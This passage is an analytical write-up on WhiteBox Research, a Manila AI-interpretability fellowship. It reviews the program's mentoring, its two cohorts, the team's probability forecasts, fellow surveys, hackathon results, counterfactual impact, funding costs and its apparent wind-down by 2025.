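Fellows who completed the program received an honorarium of 10,000 pesos, or about $178. They would have put in about 240 to 360 hours over both phases, so this comes to between 50 and 75 cents an hour. The money could help with fares and meals but not replace the income from a weekend job.

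### Sprints, mentors and a junior team

Before WhiteBox had any money, Gaurav Yadav, the EA organizer who had questioned whether the field needed more interpretability researchers, also questioned the founders' training plans. He doubted that research sprints would work well, because rushing might not be the best way to learn, but he was only 45% confident.

The team, mainly Urzo, replied that the aim was to explore quickly, not to write papers quickly. They argued that a researcher should find the mistakes and dead ends in a topic as early as possible, for example by splitting an open question into two dozen smaller ones, each answerable in a single sitting, and seeing how many can be settled in a given time. This is a fair defense of fast feedback, and Nanda gives similar advice, but it is a less convincing defense of sprints, since most research questions, even on a list for beginners,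 take longer than a few days. In the end, the team kept a two-day hackathon for practice and gave each research project three months, which largely addressed Yadav's objection.

Yadav also worried that only one team member seemed to have formal mentoring or experience in interpretability, too few for 10 to 15 trainees. Renan Araujo, who gave WhiteBox its first grant, expected finding experienced mentors to be the main difficulty. The founders had never run such a program, and some of the people they had approached, including Nanda, had not yet answered.

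The founders were confident about the training phase because Urzo had taught classes of more than 40 people and the flipped classroom meant they wouldn't have to prepare lectures. They conceded that the research phase would probably need more mentoring than they could give, so they planned for Urzo and Tahimic to advise the fellows while an outside researcher advised the two of them.

That arrangement would have left beginners relying on second-hand expertise, and it became harder to sustain after Tahimic left. The team instead recruited Clement Neo, Maheep Chaudhary and Jonathan Ng as outside mentors to work with fellows directly. Neo was an obvious choice because the fellows had just been copying his method. Ng had graduated from ARENA's first cohort and from MATS, according to his Manifund profile, but the projects listed there measure AI agents' behavior and cybersecurity abilities, which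 is different from interpretability work. Sharkey and Callum McDougall, a co-founder of ARENA, advised the organization as a whole.

WhiteBox asked mentors to meet online with one or two fellows for about 45 minutes a week. Over 13 weeks that is roughly ten hours, which is enough to catch a badly chosen experiment but leaves daily guidance to the staff. Mentoring was therefore better than in the 2023 plan but still thin.

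Araujo also worried that such a junior team might be unable to run an organization and carry out its plans. He backed it anyway because he had found Tan organized and competent, and because running the program would give the founders experience they could pass on. He was right to take the chance, at least on execution. Despite losing a founder, the team filled its places, completed the training and started the research phase on schedule.

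WhiteBox scaled down its ambitions. The founders had wanted to produce at least three serious researchers and have their trainees publish three to five good posts on a joint research blog. By spring 2024 the stated goals no longer included the blog. The career target for the first cohort was one fellow who got into a full-time safety research fellowship and would not have done so without WhiteBox. A few months later the team decided to count half-time positions too.

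### The second cohort and the regional round

WhiteBox Research kept the same two phases for the second cohort but wanted to fix some weaknesses by giving faster feedback on exercises, holding more talks and discussions to attract applicants, and having current fellows help spread the word. Urzo and Reynoso were spending considerable time improving their own interpretability skills. The team would again recruit outside mentors and might send some fellows to SPAR, another program that pairs beginners with researchers. It had also rented an office until May 2025, where fellows from either cohort could keep working after the program ended.

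The team had asked for $136,240 to fund the equivalent of 3.75 full-time jobs for nine months, or at least $86,400 to fund 2.75 for eight months. In September 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had paid for most of the first cohort, approved $93,200. Tan wrote that this covered the smaller plan, and later reported that the second cohort was under way.

Outreach also broadened beyond interpretability. On October 23, apparently in 2024, Ayrton San Joaquin, a Filipino researcher who worked on safety standards for the European Union's AI law, spoke about technical and governance research. The talk was held in person and on Zoom, and 36 people attended, according to WhiteBox Research's *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*.

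In spring 2024 the team imagined the region-wide third round as a full-time course of one to two months, but by the middle of the year it was considering a shorter bootcamp. It had not included the round in its funding request, and its budget and office lease both ran out before June 2025, when the round was due to start. There is no sign that the round took place.

Ng planned a full-time bootcamp in Singapore for that month. In the Manifund proposal, he asked for about $15,300 to teach 12 people for four weeks with material adapted from ARENA's, and named a co-founder of WhiteBox as an adviser. Participants would be drawn from Singapore's top universities and people early in their careers there, so the bootcamp did not replace a regional round for students elsewhere.

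Manila later gained a program closer to WhiteBox's format. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a free 14-week course for people in the Asia-Pacific region, listed the city among its locations for 2026. Participants study part-time and meet in person on Saturdays, but they must already be strong Python programmers. The organizers therefore have to teach less of the groundwork that took up much of WhiteBox's training, but they exclude some of the beginners WhiteBox was willing to teach.

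## Judging WhiteBox's results

WhiteBox's founders set measurable targets before they had raised any money, which makes their program easier to judge than most community building. The first target in their 2023 proposal was for trainees to place at least third in an interpretability hackathon run by the Alignment Jam, which held one roughly every three months. If the Jam did not keep to its schedule, an equally credible competition would count, even one that WhiteBox organized. The second target was an in-depth write-up of a "decisive solution" to at least one problem on Nanda's list, with more to follow at regular intervals. The third was to have at least three serious interpretability researchers by the end of the nine-month grant.

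Outsiders can easily check a hackathon place. The target of three researchers is vaguer, because a trainee could count toward it either by becoming a MATS fellow in 2024 or by reaching "a certain bar of research quality", which the founders did not define. It was also very ambitious, because a beginner hoping for a MATS place that year would have had to apply during the program or just after it.

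### The team's forecasts

By mid-2024 WhiteBox Research had new goals, and it published a probability for each. Urzo, Tan and Reynoso made separate estimates and took the simple average, a method called linear opinion pooling. The average doesn't show how much they disagreed, since 54% could come from estimates of 50%, 54% and 58% or from 20%, 60% and 82%.

| Goal | Chance of meeting it in 2024 | Chance of meeting the January–May 2025 goal, given success in 2024 | Chance of meeting both |
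|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows solve or make substantial progress on four open problems by the end of September 2024, then eight more | 54% | 55% | 30% |
| One fellow enters a safety research program, job or grant, at least half-time, who would not have done so without WhiteBox, then two more | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Four fellows spend at least ten hours a week on alignment study or interpretability projects, then four more | 79% | 89% | 70% |

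The last column is the product of the other two. For the open problems, 0.54 × 0.55 is about 0.30. Multiplying each person's estimates before averaging could give a slightly different answer. The team was less confident about 2025 than its forecasts suggest, because each forecast assumes that the team had already met the matching goal for 2024. In effect, the team thought it had about a 70% chance of missing at least one of its two targets for open problems.

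Only six fellows were working on those problems, so at least four had to succeed unless someone finished more than one. If all six had the same chance and their results were independent, a 54% chance of at least four successes means each had about a 60% chance. That was optimistic for beginners working part-time for three months, especially as their work had to be at least as rigorous as the post on the "an" neuron.

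The team raised its original forecast of 52% to 75% on July 24, after Apart Research had invited five fellows to join Apart Lab, its research fellowship, probably in October or November. The forecast then depended largely on whether one of the five would accept and work there at least half-time. This was easier to achieve than the team's spring goal of a full-time place. The team acknowledged that some fellowships were more valuable and harder to get into than others.

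All the forecasts were also based on full funding for the second cohort, but the team later received only enough for its smaller budget. The forecasts are still more useful than a promise to "build capacity", because they have numbers and deadlines. The team opened a question on Manifold, a prediction market website, for each 2024 goal, so outsiders could bet that the team would miss it.

### What the fellows thought of the training

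Ten of the 13 fellows reached the research phase, which was better than the founders had feared. The team wanted at least seven fellows to finish that phase.

WhiteBox Research also asked fellows how likely they were to recommend the training phase to a potential participant. Ten answered, and the average was 9.5 out of 10. WhiteBox also reported a "net promoter score" of +89, which is the percentage of people who answer nine or ten minus the percentage who answer six or less. With ten respondents, the score would have to be a multiple of ten. Nine respondents would give +89 if eight answered nine or ten and the other answered seven or eight, so WhiteBox may have left someone out of the calculation.

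The slip hardly matters, because even if the three fellows who did not answer had each given a five, the average would still have been about 8.5, the team's target. The fellows clearly liked the training, but they were rating a free course taught by people they saw every week, and students can enjoy a course without learning to do research.

Their career plans are more relevant. Before the training, fellows' average interest in becoming an interpretability or safety researcher was "neutral". Afterward it was "interested", which the survey defined as one of a person's top three career plans. WhiteBox had tested applicants mainly for ability, so it needed to build their motivation, and the change suggests that it did. But WhiteBox had no comparison group, and some fellows might have become more interested in AI safety anyway as AI improved. Fellows who were interested may also choose one of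 their other career plans.

### The hackathon prizes

Teams that included fellows placed in two of Apart Research's hackathons in May 2024. Reynoso worked with Ivan Enclonar, a fellow, and Lexley Villasis, who was not a fellow, on *Beyond Refusal*. It came first out of 23 entries in the AI and Democracy Hackathon and won $1,000. Three weeks later, four fellows took third place and $300 in the AI Security Evaluation Hackathon with *Say No to Mass Destruction*.

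On a generous reading, WhiteBox had met its first target from 2023. Neither event was the interpretability hackathon the founders had named, but they had allowed for a substitute, and WhiteBox described *Beyond Refusal* as related to interpretability.

First place is weak evidence that the training worked, since only one of the three winners had taken it and another was teaching it. Third place is better evidence because all four team members were fellows, though Reynoso advised them. But a hackathon lasts only a few days, and a team can win with a promising idea that it has barely tested. Both events came before the research phase, so the results reflect at most the selection of fellows and the training. WhiteBox had chosen very able people, and some of them might have done well in a hackathon without the training.

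### Places in research programs

Admission to a research program is stronger evidence than a prize, because another organization must commit money or a mentor's time to the fellow. Apart invited all five fellows who placed in its hackathons to join Apart Lab, and it was also hosting two fellows as interns. Much of the outside approval WhiteBox could report by mid-2024 therefore came from one organization.

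It is unclear how many of the five accepted, or whether WhiteBox met any of its three goals for 2024. In the final reports on Manifund, Tan accounted for the donations and linked to a separate retrospective on the first cohort, but did not say how the forecasts turned out. The fellows' later papers and posts are also hard to trace.

The clearest later success was that of a teacher, Reynoso, who became a research fellow at Pivotal Research, an AI safety organization, and worked on interpretability there. Designing WhiteBox's curriculum and mentoring its fellows probably helped. But Reynoso already had a computer science degree with highest honors from the country's top university and a job as a machine learning engineer, so this might have happened without WhiteBox.

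Villasis is now president of AI Safety Diliman, which has support from Kairos, a nonprofit that helps AI safety groups grow. Several people around WhiteBox stayed in AI safety, but WhiteBox's goals were about its fellows.

WhiteBox's goal for 2024 counted only counterfactual admissions, meaning those that would not have happened without the program. This is hard to show for a program that chooses its participants well. Suppose that three fellows won places in research programs and that each would have had a one-in-three chance without WhiteBox. On average, one of them would have got in anyway, so the program's effect was two places. If each already had a 90% chance, the same three admissions would reflect an effect of only 0.3 of a place. Prizes and survey scores have the same limitation, because nobody knows what these 13 people would have won, or wanted to do, without the training.

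The team could have followed up with the 40 applicants it rejected and compared the fellows with those who had narrowly missed a place. This would have taken little effort, since the team had already invited every applicant to its Discord server. But the comparison would have been rough, because some rejected applicants knew more about machine learning than the fellows did, and those who joined the server also got some benefit from WhiteBox. The groups would also have been very small. If three of the 13 fellows and one of 13 near misses had entered research programs, the difference could easily be luck.

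For a group this small, individual histories would be more informative. A fellow who had never heard of interpretability before joining WhiteBox, and whose mentor there later recommended them for a job, is much stronger evidence of the program's effect than one who was already applying to MATS.

### What the program cost

Donors gave $12,420 to the first cohort through Manifund, nearly all of it from Renan Araujo. LTFF contributed $61,460 and then another $10,120, bringing the total to $84,000. That is about $6,500 for each of the 13 people admitted, or $8,400 for each of the ten who reached the research phase. WhiteBox spent about 71% of the Manifund money on salaries and the rest on operations such as a retreat, room rental and food.

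The teaching itself cost less than this, because the same grants paid for public events and for the staff's own study of interpretability. But the total leaves out $2,005 from a later appeal, which Tan used for salaries in September 2024 while the team was finishing the first cohort and preparing the second. Counting all of it would add about $150 per fellow.

These costs are modest next to those of MATS, a leading program. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month, so $84,000 would cover three months of stipends for five or six of them, before housing, travel or staff. But MATS fellows are much closer to doing useful research. Jonathan Ng's planned four-week bootcamp would have cost about $1,275 per person, even in Singapore. This suggests that the length of the program and the number of paid staff affected WhiteBox's costs more than Manila's low rents did.

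The cost per success depends on how many admissions would not have happened without WhiteBox, and that number is unknown. If there was one in 2024, as WhiteBox was aiming for, it cost up to $84,000. If there were three, they cost up to $28,000 each. The other fellows may have benefited in ways that took longer to show, and some of the money paid for a curriculum and a selection process that the team could reuse.

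Reusing them did not make the second cohort cheaper. The team planned more staff time than in its original proposal, which probably outweighed any savings. It hoped that at least 12 people would complete the training and ten would complete the research phase. If it met those targets exactly, LTFF's $93,200 would come to about $7,800 per person trained and $9,300 per person who finished.

WhiteBox also failed to find a second major funder. Its public appeal raised $2,005 from 14 donations. Meta Charity Funders rejected its application, and the Nonlinear Network, another funding source, showed no interest. LTFF provided about 92% of the roughly $179,000 in these grants and donations. LTFF approved the second cohort before any of the deadlines for the team's 2024 goals had passed, so it had to rely on early signs such as the survey and the hackathons.

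### Whether WhiteBox still operates

EA Philippines' *May 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reported that the second cohort was "coming to a close", with a Demo Day planned for June 1 and 2. This was later than the October to March schedule the team had suggested as a possibility. It is uncertain how many fellows completed the cohort or what they did afterwards.

On an undated donation page that was online in August 2025, WhiteBox Research still described itself in the present tense as a nonprofit aiming to develop more safety researchers in Asia. This is weak evidence that it was active, because a fundraising page can stay up after a project ends. The page listed WhiteBox as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a Texas charity, so it may not have had a US charity of its own to dissolve.

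WhiteBox has probably stopped training people, even if no one has formally shut it down. Tan now writes about it in the past tense in his online profile, though that could mean only that he has left. Reynoso has left too, the last known grant was due to run out in spring 2025, and there is no sign of a third cohort.
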